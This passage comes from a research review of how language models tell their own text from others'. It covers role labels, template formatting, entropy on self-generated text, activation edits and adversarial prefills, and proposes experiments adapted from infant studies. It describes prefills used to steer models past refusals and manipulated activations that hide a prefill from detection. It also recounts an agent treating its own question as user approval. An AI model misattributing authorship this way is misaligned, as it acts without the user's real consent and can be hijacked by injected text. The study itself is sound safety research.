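| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | First | −41 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning | Second | −4 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | First | −53 | +56 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Second | −36 | +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Second | −100 | +20 |
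| GLM-5.3-Flash | First | −8 | +52 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Second | 0 | +66 |

The larger changes are good evidence that the models use the same internal difference for more than one purpose, since random directions changed the share by at most two points. But five of the 18 edits had no effect. Without reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B still acted as the setter after an edit that stopped it from claiming the message. The edits did not change the role label, so the model may have relied on the label or on some other information.

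In the eight trial games, every model that qualified acted as the setter whenever the assistant had announced it, and never when the user had. There was therefore almost no room for an edit to move a model's role in the wrong direction, yet Li and colleagues stress that none did.

The game resembles real failures more closely than the authorship question does, because agents act on messages without anyone asking who wrote them. In one transcript that Dwyer describes, Claude asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and then treated its own question as the user's approval. Confusion about sources also matters for prompt injection, since an agent has to know whose instructions to follow.

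### What the template adds

The text of the message was the same in all three roles, but the formatting around it often differed. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's chat template puts an empty reasoning block, a pair of markers with nothing between them, before each earlier assistant message but not before user or system messages. The empty block was therefore an extra clue that a message was the assistant's.

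Li and colleagues used the template's option to leave out the block. When the model answered without reasoning, its probability of claiming an assistant message fell from 0.79 to 0.10. The self-index on the message text had been present at all 64 layers but remained at only nine early ones. The word "assistant" still preceded the message, but it was not enough to prevent these drops.

The block mattered less when the model reasoned first. Even without the block, the model claimed 63% of assistant messages as its own, and the self-index remained at 51 layers. The gpt-oss models also depended less on their extra formatting. When the researchers hid that formatting from later parts of the conversation, the smaller model's rate fell from 0.77 to 0.61 and the larger one's from 0.97 to 0.94.

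Li and colleagues argue that formatting can't explain the self-index, because their edits make models claim user messages as their own even though those messages have no such formatting. But the values they copied into those messages came from assistant messages that did have it, so the edits may have copied the formatting's effects too. They also point out that phi-4 and Granite-4.1-30B have a self-index without extra formatting, but neither model could identify who wrote a message. All seven models that passed the main test have templates that add something to assistant messages. Gemma-4-31B is a better counterexample, since its template adds nothing and it passed when a user request came first.

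The formatting also complicates a comparison between versions of Qwen. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same internal design as Qwen3.8-27B but no self-index. Li and colleagues suggest that the index may develop when developers train a model to work as an agent, because an agent has to keep its own records apart from everything else. But the older models' templates don't add the empty block, and Qwen3.8-27B also loses nearly all of its index without the block when it doesn't reason. Training may still explain part of the difference, because with reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B claimed most assistant messages even without the block, while Qwen3.6-27B claimed none.

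In normal use, an empty reasoning block is a reliable sign that the assistant wrote a message, so a model can reasonably rely on it. But it could mislead an experimenter. If a user pastes the model's answer back, the copy arrives without the block, and the model may treat the copy differently from the original for that reason alone.

### Labels and authorship

The models had not written any of the descriptions, so when Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" about the ledger page, its answer matched the label but was false. A model that was excellent at recognising its own writing might have truthfully said that it had written none of the messages, and it would have failed the test. The experiments by Li and colleagues are designed to measure whether a model uses the label, not whether it also matters who really generated the text.

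*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) tested models on words they had actually produced. Psychologists use "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell whether a memory came from outside or from one's own imagination. In some trials, the model saw a complete pair of words, such as "needle" and "thread", and had to repeat the second. In others, it saw only the first word and had to supply the second itself. In both cases, it then had to say where the second word had come from.

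When this question came in the same turn as the word pair or shortly after it, all six models were right about every word they had supplied. In another experiment, the models worked through a series of pairs before being asked about any of them. They were right about 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the words they had been given, even though the pairs and questions were all in the same conversation.

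This may be because the models usually guessed that a word came from outside, not because they had less information about their own words. Without feedback on their answers, they were right about 38% of their own words and 76% of the others, which fits that explanation. Ranjan and colleagues also calculated a measure that separates discrimination from this bias. It was close to zero for most of the models, with Llama 3.3 70B a clear exception.

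The task was also harder than reading a label. The models had to repeat the words they were given, so every word appeared in an assistant message, and a model had to check whether the user had written it first. Li and colleagues asked about the message immediately before the question, so a model that passes their test may still lose track of sources in a longer conversation, even if all the labels are correct.

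### Is this a "functional self"?

Li and colleagues call what they measured a functional self, meaning the ability to tell what belongs to one's own role from what comes from elsewhere. They make no claim about conscious experience, but the name still suggests more than the experiments tested.

*On the functional self of LLMs*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, had earlier used the term differently, for a lasting set of values, preferences, outlooks and habits, and perhaps goals. The post distinguished this from the assistant character that a model learns to play, while Li and colleagues' test is entirely about the assistant's role. A model could have stable values without being able to track who wrote what, or the reverse.

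A self should also be reasonably stable, but the self-index changes with the order of the messages and with an empty pair of markers. Konrad argues in *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* that a model's self-reports are evidence of how it behaves with a particular prompt, but not by themselves evidence that it has a model of itself. Konrad changed the internal activity of three models and asked them to report on emotion-like states. Examples from the wrong source shifted the reports towards the answers in those examples. Konrad recommends checking that such reports stay the same when the surrounding prompt changes. Qwen3.8-27B's answers without reasoning would fail this kind of check.

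Models also don't seem to store everything about themselves separately. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined how a model keeps track of characters that the user and the assistant take turns describing. It found no separate "user slot" or "assistant slot", and the results were the same when the user and the assistant described themselves. This doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who studied how a label affects a whole message, but it suggests that the self-index marks who is speaking and doesn't store facts about the speaker.

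The comparison with corollary discharge is similarly limited because that signal accompanies an animal's own action, whereas an experimenter can produce the self-index by putting the assistant label on a stranger's text. "Source monitoring", psychologists' term for judging where information came from, would be a more accurate name for what these models do. The short program that looked up labels in the basil example could also answer Li and colleagues' question, and nobody would say that it had a self. Unlike that program, some of the language models have a single internal difference that affects the predicted next word, the answer about authorship and the role the model takes in a game.

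## Can a model compare what it meant to write with what appears?

The infants in Bahrick and Watson's study could feel themselves kick while a bib hid their legs. Models in the Mirror-Window Game had no similar signal, but a model in an ordinary chat might have one. Before each token appears, the model computes how likely every possible token is, so it could compare that prediction with the token that follows.

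A language model can compare a word with its own predictions, but it doesn't directly sense whether it wrote that word. The model outputs probabilities, and separate software picks a token from them. The model then processes that token the same way whether the software picked it or a programmer typed it in. If a model gives "dry" a probability of 0.9 and a programmer inserts "dry", everything inside the model is the same as if it had written the word itself. It can detect an inserted word only if the word differs from what it would probably have written, or if the formatting around the word reveals the insertion.

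### Entropy and surprise

Suppose a model has written "Water it when the top of the soil feels" and there are only three possible next words. It gives "dry" a probability of 0.90, and "light" and "crumbly" 0.05 each. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability:

S = −log p(word)

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. "Dry" has a surprise of 0.11 nats and "light" has 3.00. Entropy is the average surprise to expect if the software picks the next word according to these probabilities:

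H = −Σ p(word) × log p(word)

The entropy here is 0.39 nats. If the three probabilities were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it would be 1.09. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before a word appears, while surprise measures how unexpected that word is. A model's own words can be surprising too, since the software will pick the unlikely word "light" about one time in 20.

### Five models and their own answers

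G. and Lindsey used entropy to test whether models treat their own text differently from other models' text, without asking them about it. Five chat models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), answered the same 20 questions, such as how to make a good cup of coffee. Each model then read all five sets of answers under the assistant label while the researchers measured the entropy of its predictions. Every model had the lowest entropy, meaning it was most confident, when reading its own answers.

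When the models were tested on one another's answers, Llama and Qwen were each most confident on their own text. More formulaic answers from Llama wouldn't explain this, because every model should then have predicted them easily.

With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the researchers also put the answers in the user's turn or removed the chat template. The model was still more confident on its own text, though the difference was largest in the assistant's turn. Of these conditions, putting the answers in the user's turn is the closest to mirrored input, but the context lacks the earlier copy that makes a pasted reply easy to predict.

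The advantage depended on model size. G. and Lindsey compared two or three models in each of four size classes. The advantage was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The top of that range is about equal to the total uncertainty in the "dry" example.

Some of the paper's other comparisons show larger differences but are weaker evidence. For example, Llama's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on ordinary web pages. Web pages differ from chat replies in author, subject, style and format, and any of these could account for the difference.

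### Training without practice

The base version of Llama was about as confident reading the chat version's answers as the other models' answers. To find out when the difference develops, G. and Lindsey tested OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model whose developers have released versions from several stages of training. The table compares each version's entropy on its own text with its entropy on text by the five other models.

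| Training so far | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without a template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Plus imitating example answers | Lower on its own text | Higher on its own text |
| Plus learning from pairs of better and worse answers | Lower on its own text | Lower on its own text |
| Plus rewards for its own answers to checkable problems | Lower, by a wider margin | Lower, by a wider margin |

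The difference appeared after the model had only imitated example answers, and it spread to other formats after training on pairs of answers. Neither method requires the model to practise on text it has just written. These findings seem to weaken G. and Lindsey's earlier explanation, which relied on such practice. They had reasoned that a model might learn to recognise its own text because what it writes during post-training becomes its later input, much as an infant learns what its legs do by kicking.

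They suggest a simpler process, in which training only on the assistant's turns makes a model more confident in those turns. The model then produces less surprising text, and reading unsurprising text makes it more confident still.

### How surprise changes confidence

To test the last step of that process, the researchers gave a model a fixed context, added a single token, and measured the entropy of the next prediction. They varied the token from the model's favourite to much less likely ones. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

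(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

H and H′ are the entropy before and after the token arrives, and S is the token's surprise. The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is zero when the token's surprise equals the expected surprise under the model. If a were 0.2 and β were zero, a token with twice the expected surprise would raise the entropy by 20%.

The value of a was similar for the chat model in a chat, the chat model reading web pages and the base model reading web pages. The value of β was near zero for web pages but strongly negative in chats, so in a chat the model became more confident even after a token that was just as surprising as expected.

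G. and Lindsey also found directions in the model's activations that tracked the surprise of the latest token. Pushing the activations towards high surprise raised the entropy of the output, and pushing them towards low surprise reduced it. Pushing them along directions that tracked entropy itself barely changed the output. This is good evidence that the surprise signal affects the model's confidence rather than just accompanying it.

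The base model also grew more confident as it continued its own text, provided the software kept picking likely tokens, so the link between surprise and confidence isn't specific to assistants. But another comparison suggests that something more changes when a chat model reads its own text. When the researchers kept the conversation format the same but replaced the assistant's messages with ones from a Qwen model, the directions that tracked entropy and surprise became almost unrelated to the original ones. The Qwen model had only 3 billion parameters, however, so its messages may also have been worse.

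### A topic before the first word

When people start a sentence, they usually have in mind what it will be about as well as the next word. To look for something similar in models, G. and Lindsey used eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting." The others asked for a sport, a chemical element, an art form, a technology, a historical figure, a philosopher and an invention. They collected 50 answers to each from the chat and base versions of Llama. For all eight requests, the chat model named fewer different things and gave its most common answer more often.

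This shows only that the chat model strongly favours certain answers. The researchers next tested what happens when its answer starts with something else. They prefilled the answer with a few words, such as "Haggis is", after either the open request or a specific request to describe haggis, and measured the entropy of the continuation.

The chat model was less confident after the open request for all eight topics, and there the prefill probably conflicted with the food it would have chosen. The base model was more confident after the open request, perhaps because the prefill narrowed what could follow it.

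The base model's result makes it less likely that the open requests simply make any continuation harder to predict. But a chat model may also predict text about haggis more easily when a user has asked for haggis, whether or not it had planned to write about pizza.

### Replacing the stored request

G. and Lindsey then asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly whether researchers had written the beginning of its answer. They told it there was a 50% chance that they had. The model had to answer the request, analyse its answer and give a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

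As a model reads a conversation, it stores numbers for each token, and the processing of later tokens draws on them. The researchers replaced the numbers stored for the user's request with those from a different request, and left the answer unchanged. They did this in two ways:

- **To cause a false alarm:** The model answered "Think of a food" freely and would normally have said that its answer was not prefilled. The researchers replaced the stored numbers with those from "Describe haggis". This produced a false report of a prefill for all eight topics, although in three of them it failed if the replacement began with the first word of the answer.
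- **To hide a real prefill:** The researchers prefilled "Haggis is" after the open request, then replaced the stored numbers with those from "Describe haggis". They tested the five topics where short prefills reliably led to detection. Before the replacement, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99. Afterwards it fell below 0.01 for food, sport, art form and technology, and to 0.16 for chemical element.

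The replacement worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer and was about to analyse it. By then, neither the answer nor the numbers stored for it could change, so the model's verdict must depend on comparing the answer with something stored for the text of the user's request.

G. and Lindsey describe this stored information as the model's intent. But the numbers for "Describe haggis" also contain the request itself. From the request alone, a model could detect that an answer about pizza doesn't fit, without having planned anything, just as an outside reader could. To separate the plan from the request, the replacement numbers would have to come from the same open-ended request in a case where the model was about to choose a different food.

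The model's ordinary verdicts, without any replacement, are harder to explain this way. Haggis is a good answer to "Think of a food", so the model can't detect the prefill from the request alone. It also needs some information about what it would have chosen or how it would have begun. It could get some of this from style, and the instructions told it to look for phrases it would not naturally use.

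### Verdicts and confidence can come apart

The surprise signal that affects entropy might also have produced these verdicts. To test this, the researchers split the replacement's effect into one part along the directions that tracked entropy and surprise and another along all other directions. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, and the second reproduced the full effect.

A model's confidence and its stated verdict seem to use different mechanisms, so implicit and explicit recognition could disagree, much as an infant may look longer at one screen and still fail the mirror test. However, the evidence comes from a single model, and surprise might affect activations in ways that the researchers' directions did not capture.

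In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in what models do. They collected harmless either-or questions that a model answered the same way across seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice. For example, if Claude Opus 4.5 always preferred indie games, the inserted text favoured blockbusters. They recorded whether the model went back to its usual choice, and also asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

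Opus 4.5 correctly flagged 9% to 35% of the opposing texts, depending on where they appeared, and never raised a false alarm. But it often abandoned a text without flagging it, or flagged a text and still went along with it.

| Where the inserted text appeared | Flagged but followed | Abandoned but not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| In the reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |
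| In an earlier reply | 4% | 28% |

Across all the models, the rates of flagging and abandoning were almost unrelated (correlation 0.08). When another model had reworded the inserted reasoning, Claude models flagged it much more often but did not consistently abandon it more often. Abandonment depended much more on whether the text argued against the model's usual choice.

A model that abandons the text and goes back to indie games may only be answering the question again, so this is weak evidence that it noticed anything. Failing to flag the text is also weak evidence that the model lacks the relevant information. Opus 4.5 flagged 95% of the inserted reasoning when prompted more explicitly. But when Wang and colleagues merely asked 14 models to continue altered conversations, only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever pointed out the change, and they rarely did.

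### "Did you mean to say that?"

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes a more direct test of whether a model consults its earlier activations. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, such as one about a painting hanging crookedly, and asked what word came to mind. He then inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's answer and asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models usually said it was an accident.

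A model could work this out by rereading the conversation, since bread has nothing to do with a crooked painting. To test whether it also used what it had computed earlier, Lindsey changed its activations. He recorded the activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracted the average for 100 other words, which left a pattern associated with bread. He then added this pattern to the model's activations as it read the sentence, before it reached the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then said more often that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason for thinking of the word.

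Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, using several controls:

- Adding the pattern for a random other word did not have the same effect, so the disturbance alone can't explain the change.
- Adding the correct pattern only after the inserted word, while the model read the question about it, did not have the same effect either. The pattern had to be there before the word appeared.
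- The model could usually still copy out the sentence accurately at suitable strengths, so the pattern had not simply overwritten it.

The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and weaker in many other Claude models. Lindsey reports its size only in charts, without percentages. His figure of about 20% comes from a different test, in which Opus 4.1 had to notice and name a concept that he had added to its activations. Adding the pattern worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model's layers in that test, but slightly past the middle in the test with inserted words, so the two abilities may depend on different mechanisms.

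The result is close to what we should see if the model compares what it intended with what it wrote, but it has the same weakness as the haggis experiment. The pattern may have changed how the model interpreted the sentence as well as what it planned to say. A model can copy a sentence correctly while still treating it as related to bread, and "bread" would then seem a sensible answer on rereading.

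### The same question on open models

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, put Lindsey's question to ten openly available models without changing their activations. They prefilled the opening of an answer to a harmful request and let the model continue. When the prefill changed whether the model refused, the models still said they had meant their answer 25.3% of the time on average.

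Models with at least 8 billion parameters did best. Qwen3-14B claimed about 87% of its normal answers and 12.7% of the prefilled ones, the largest difference of any model. The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models either claimed both kinds of answer at similar rates or claimed the prefilled ones more often.

When the models disowned an answer, they mostly gave reasons to do with safety. Nguyen and colleagues therefore edited six models to remove an internal direction involved in refusing harmful requests. After the edit, the difference in how the models judged normal and prefilled answers almost disappeared. Before the edit, then, the models seem to have judged largely whether an assistant should say such a thing, which doesn't require any trace of what they had planned. In most cases, however, removing a random direction also weakened the models' ability to tell the answers apart, so refusal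 may not be the whole explanation.

The wording of the question mattered too. When the researchers asked whether anyone had tampered with the answer, Qwen3-14B almost always said no, whether or not someone had. The same model had done best when asked whether it meant what it said. An experimenter who asked only about tampering would have concluded that it couldn't distinguish its own answers from altered ones.

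### Criticisms of adding concepts

Most attempts to repeat Lindsey's work have tested whether a model can detect an added concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tried 821 concepts on two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected an added concept in 54% of usable answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 32%. Neither reported one when the researchers had added nothing. But the models often named the wrong concept, and three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect something unusual without being able to identify it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) similarly reports that models use different circuits to detect a concept and to name it.

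*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports no successes in 400 trials on the same Llama model. This is weak evidence that Llama lacks the ability, because the experiment used only two concepts and a compressed version of the model, and it required the model to name the concept as well as notice it. It also tested only layers later than the one where Lederman and Mahowald had the most success.

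Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added a comparison that Lindsey's test lacked. In some trials they left the activations alone and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Two models that had passed the original test often reported an added thought in these trials too. Even when they could answer "the text was manipulated", they did not reliably distinguish these trials from those with altered activations. A general sensitivity to anything odd would be enough to produce this result.

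The post *Introspection or entropy* makes a related objection after testing 14 open models. Adding a concept made many of them less sure of answers that would normally be a confident "no", even when the question was whether the Earth is flat. If a model is only becoming less certain, an increase in "yes" answers is weak evidence that it has detected the concept. A researcher who worked on *Latent Introspection* (2026) replied that the post's tests kept adding the concept while the models answered. *Latent Introspection* stopped adding it before the model answered and still found a signal, though only in the probabilities of the answers, not in the answers the model gave.

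These criticisms are less damaging to the test with inserted words. If the models only reacted to something odd, adding a second oddity should have made them more likely to disown "bread", or at least no less likely. Instead, adding the matching concept made them accept it, and adding a random concept did not. General uncertainty also can't easily explain why the match mattered. *Introspection or entropy* itself accepts that some models use earlier internal information to decide whether an inserted output was theirs, although it doesn't count this as introspection.

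### Is the text merely unsurprising?

A lean explanation, of the kind Haith wanted for infants, is that a model's own text is unsurprising to it. This accounts for much of the evidence, because each model should predict its own answers relatively easily, and low surprise makes its next predictions more confident. It could also explain Lindsey's result, since adding the pattern for "bread" probably made "bread" a more likely answer. Lindsey suggests that the models check how likely the word was, given their stored predictions.

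Comparing intended text with actual text would resemble corollary discharge, except that a language model predicts the user's words as well as its own. If a user writes "the capital of France is Paris", the model will assign the last word a high probability even though the user wrote it. High probability is therefore a poor sign that the model wrote a word, unless the model combines it with other information, such as the role label.

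Low surprise does not explain all of the results. In chats, Llama became more confident even when a token was exactly as surprising as expected, which suggests that the chat format has a separate effect. The researchers could also reverse Llama's verdict about a prefill after it had finished the answer, without using the directions that tracked surprise.

A defender of the lean explanation could reply that, when asked about its answer, the model recalculates how likely that answer was. The replaced request would change the result, and the calculation could use different directions from the signal that affects entropy. G. and Lindsey's experiment doesn't exclude this, but it does show that a model's confidence while reading and its later statement about a prefill are separate measurements, so neither can substitute for the other.

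## How could the infant experiments be adapted for language models?

Each experiment on language models described so far isolates one or two of the abilities that could help a model with the pasted basil sentence. Infant researchers made more progress by repeating the same comparison and removing a different clue each time. Bahrick and Watson, for example, first hid the infants' legs and then replaced the film of another infant with a film of the same infant. Language models could be given a similar series of tests. The design below is a proposal based on the evidence from infants, robots and models, and its scores are invented for illustration.

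### Matching the conditions

Most of the infant conditions have a rough equivalent in a chat.

| Infant experiment | Version for a language model | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Live image of the infant's own legs | The user immediately sends the model's last message back | The infant sees continuous movement, while the model receives one finished copy |
| Film of another infant's legs | The user sends another model's answer to the same request | The two answers may also differ in style, length and quality |
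| Yoked replay | The user's messages come from an echo recorded in another conversation | The model may write the same thing in both conversations, so the replay can match by accident |
| Delayed image | The echo arrives several turns later | A delay in turns is only a distance in the text, and the original is still in the context |
| Adult who copies the infant | The user paraphrases the model | A mimic keeps the form of an action, while a paraphrase changes the form and keeps the meaning |
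| Legs hidden by a bib | The software removes the earlier turns | The infant still feels its legs, but the model loses its only record |
| Looking time | Entropy while reading, or unprompted remarks | Entropy falls for almost any repeated text, and a model may notice an echo without mentioning it |

The bib condition is the hardest to reproduce, because a model that no longer has its earlier answer in context can only guess what it would have written, as in the Mirror-Window Game.

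With an open model, researchers could try something closer to a bib. The model stores numbers for the marker that ends its answer, and it computes them while the answer is still visible. Researchers could hide the answer but not the marker while the model reads the user's copy. For comparison, they would do the same with an answer by another model. The numbers for both markers would probably include some summary of the hidden answer, so a summary alone should not make the model treat its own answer differently.

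Requests in the yoked replay should allow many different answers, and the experimenter should measure how often recordings match by chance before using them as a control.

Neither substitute for looking time is good enough by itself, so the experimenter should also ask the model directly. With infants, each extra measurement lengthens the session and tires the infant. With a language model, the experimenter can copy the conversation just after the echo and continue each copy separately. In one copy, the model replies freely. In another, the user asks who wrote the text, and in a third, the experimenter only records entropy. Because the copies are separate, a hint in one measurement can't affect the others.

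### Tests made for people

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* that researchers should stop giving AI systems tests designed for people and develop tests for AI instead. This is a strong objection to interpreting a model's score as one would a child's. Psychologists know roughly when children pass the mirror test and which other abilities appear around the same time, but they have no such background for language models, so a model's pass would be hard to interpret.

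The objection is weaker when applied to borrowing controls. A yoked control works the same way whether the subject is an infant, a robot or a program, and it requires no assumptions about the subject's mind. The proposed design therefore uses the infant experiments' controls but not their ages or pass marks. In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2023) similarly sets aside whether machines can have mental capacities and asks only what researchers can infer from a model's answers.

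People who study animal minds have faced this problem for over a century. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz describe how a badly chosen test can miss an ability. Early researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. An experimenter carried a reward behind a screen in a container, left the reward there and showed the dog the empty container, and the dog often failed to find the reward. Later research showed that the container distracted the dogs, and several other measures now suggest that they can keep track of hidden objects.

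Voudouris and colleagues compare this to language models' trouble with large sums, which often arises because a model processes common groups of digits as single tokens. Tokenization could also spoil a contingency test. If the user's reply depended on the number of letters in the model's message, the model might miss the connection only because it doesn't process letters one by one. The reply should depend on something models handle easily, such as whether the message is a question.

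A test can also make a subject appear to have an ability it lacks. Clever Hans, a horse in early 20th-century Germany, appeared to solve arithmetic problems by tapping his hoof. Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* how the psychologist Oscar Pfungst found the explanation in 1907. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. He had been stopping when he saw small changes in the questioner's expression.

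In a chat, an extra space, an empty reasoning block or a phrase such as "look closely" could reveal the condition if it appears in only one, much as a questioner's face could in the infant experiments. A script with no access to the condition should therefore write the user's other messages. The experimenter should also compare the full token sequences, including markers, to check that they differ only where intended.

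### Eight versions of one conversation

The core design varies whether the model generated a text, whether the transcript labels it as the assistant's, and whether the user repeats it. The combinations make eight versions of each conversation.

Suppose the user asks which herb to grow on a windowsill and how to keep it alive. The experimenter takes either the model's own answer or another model's answer of similar length and quality, and places it early in the conversation under the assistant label or the user label. A short filler message takes up the other role's turn, so both versions have the same number of turns. Later the user sends either an exact copy of the text or a different passage about herbs, and then asks, "Did you generate the herb advice near the start of this conversation?"

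Four simple systems would answer this question differently:

- A string matcher says yes whenever the user has repeated the text.
- A label reader says yes whenever the early copy has the assistant label.
- A style recogniser says yes whenever the text is in the model's own style.
- An intention comparer says yes if the text fits what the model was about to write when the text appeared. It says no to anything in the user's turn, where the model was not about to write an answer.

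| Who generated the text? | Label on the early copy | Does the user repeat it? | String matcher | Label reader | Style recogniser | Intention comparer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model | Assistant | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model | User | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The model | User | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Another model | Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
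| Another model | Assistant | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Another model | User | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Another model | User | No | No | No | No | No |

The echo test that circulated online used only the combination in the top row, where all four systems answer yes. Many models could therefore pass it without anyone learning how they did it. Other combinations separate the systems. If the user repeats text that another model wrote and that carried the user label from the start, only the string matcher answers yes. If the model's own text carries the user label and nobody repeats it, only the style recogniser answers yes.

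A real model will probably combine several clues. Suppose it says yes to 90% of its own texts under the assistant label and 40% under the user label, and to 60% and 10% of the other model's texts. The experimenter can then calculate whether the label matters more for the model's own texts:

interaction = (own text, assistant − own text, user) − (other text, assistant − other text, user)

Here the result is (90 − 40) − (60 − 10) = 0. The label adds 50 percentage points regardless of who wrote the text, and authorship adds 30 regardless of the label, so the model seems to use them as two separate clues. A pure intention comparer would give (100 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 100.

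A model that said yes only when both the label and the style were right would also score 100. To distinguish it from a model that compares the text with what it intended to write, the design needs one more kind of text, based on G. and Lindsey's haggis experiment. The experimenter asks the model specifically about mint, then places its answer under the open request for a herb, where the model nearly always chooses basil. The label and style are right and mint is a sensible answer, but it isn't what the model was going to write. A model that relies on label and style would still claim the text as its own, while one that compares it with its intention would not.

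If the model labels the mint answer as not its own, it might have compared the text with its plan, or it might have relied on knowledge of its habits, such as usually picking basil. To test the second explanation, the experimenter could give another model 50 of the first model's earlier answers and ask it to judge the same transcript. If the second model does equally well, the first could have succeeded without access to its own plan.

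### Scoring the answers

A model that says yes to everything will claim all of its own texts, so the experimenter has to count its mistakes too. Suppose a model says yes to 80% of its own texts, its hit rate, and to 30% of the other model's, its false-alarm rate. Psychologists combine the two in a measure called d-prime, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes:

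d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Since z(0.80) is 0.842 and z(0.30) is −0.524, d′ is about 1.37. d′ estimates the same quantity as X in Davidson and colleagues' model, so it stays the same if a language model only becomes less likely to claim texts as its own.

If a string matcher claims every repeated text, its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100% in the conversations with an echo. The value of z(1) is infinite, so researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of yes answers and 1 to the number of trials. With 50 trials of each kind, both rates become 50.5/51, or 0.99. Both z values are then 2.33, so d′ is zero.

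The experimenter should calculate separate d′ values for the label and for repetition. For the label d′, a "yes" answer counts as a hit if the early copy has the assistant label and as a false alarm if it has the user label. A model that answers only from the label would then have a very high d′ for the label and a d′ of zero for authorship.

### A robot in front of a mirror

The eight conversations can't test contingency, because the model sees each text only once it is finished and can't change what comes next. Researchers have already run contingency tests with robots. In *A Bayesian Robot That Distinguishes "Self" from "Other"*, Gold and Scassellati (2007) used Nico, a humanoid robot with the proportions of a one-year-old. Nico made a sweeping arm movement about every five seconds and compared three explanations for each object it saw: the object was part of itself, another moving agent,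 or inanimate.

For the "self" explanation, the program multiplied probabilities over time:

likelihood of "self" = P(M₁ | Φ₁) × P(M₂ | Φ₂) × …

M is whether the object moved at a given moment, and Φ is whether the robot's motors were running. The program initially set all of these probabilities to 0.5. After the robot had watched its own arm for four minutes, the probability of seeing movement was about 0.73 when its motors were running and 0.11 when they weren't. The probability of seeing an inanimate object move was 0.02.

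One moment when the arm and the object both move therefore favours "self" over "inanimate" by 0.73/0.02, or 36.5 to 1. The program started with odds of 8 to 1 in favour of "inanimate", because most objects are inanimate. After one such observation the odds are 4.6 to 1 for "self", and after two they are about 166 to 1.

To model another agent, the program used a copy of its "self" model but treated the motor activity as unknown. A close parallel is a second copy of a language model writing in another conversation. It has the same tendencies as the first copy, but the first has no record of what the second is doing. The three explanations also translate fairly well to a chat, where a text may follow the model's own output, come from another writer or be a fixed document.

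Gold and Scassellati repeated the experiment 20 times. Each time, the robot classed its mirror image as "self" after one complete arm movement. It also correctly classed the experimenter as another agent, even though he sometimes barely moved and sometimes juggled. Stoytchev reports that a later version from 2009 was not fooled by a person who tried to mimic the robot. The exact copycat was the easiest case for Stoytchev's own program once it had an estimate of the robot's delay.

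In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati calls the robot Nico's method "this dumb simple algorithm". He and Gold suggest that the mirror test may measure only how well an animal adapts to new kinds of visual feedback. They acknowledge that Nico did not take the whole test, since it never had to find a mark on its own face.

### Finding oneself in a game

Video games offer a version closer to what language models can do. In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas and colleagues had 124 people play simple games in which they first had to work out which of several candidates on the screen they controlled. People did this nearly optimally, while well-known deep reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error and excel at much more complex games, were far from optimal.

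A more recent model can work out which object it controls in at least some games. *Reason to Play* (2026) includes a case study of a reasoning model that was given a set of coloured objects without being told which one it controlled. Its first piece of reasoning ran to 12,115 characters, mostly about this problem. It considered whether it was the green object or the dark blue one and what each could do. It then chose "up", observed the result and concluded that it was the dark blue one.

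A contingency test should test for this, because no label identified the object and the model had to act to identify it. One case study doesn't show how often models succeed. Training data also probably includes a lot of text about games in which the player controls a character, so models may have learned to look for a character they control.

### Which stream depends on the model?

In a text version, the model could write a short message on each of 20 turns and see two replies after each one, marked A and B. One stream of replies depends on what the model has just written. The other is a recording of the same kind of stream from another conversation. The model may write whatever it likes, and at the end it has to say which stream depends on its messages. Those messages stay in its context, so it has a record of its actions, which was missing from the Mirror-Window Game.

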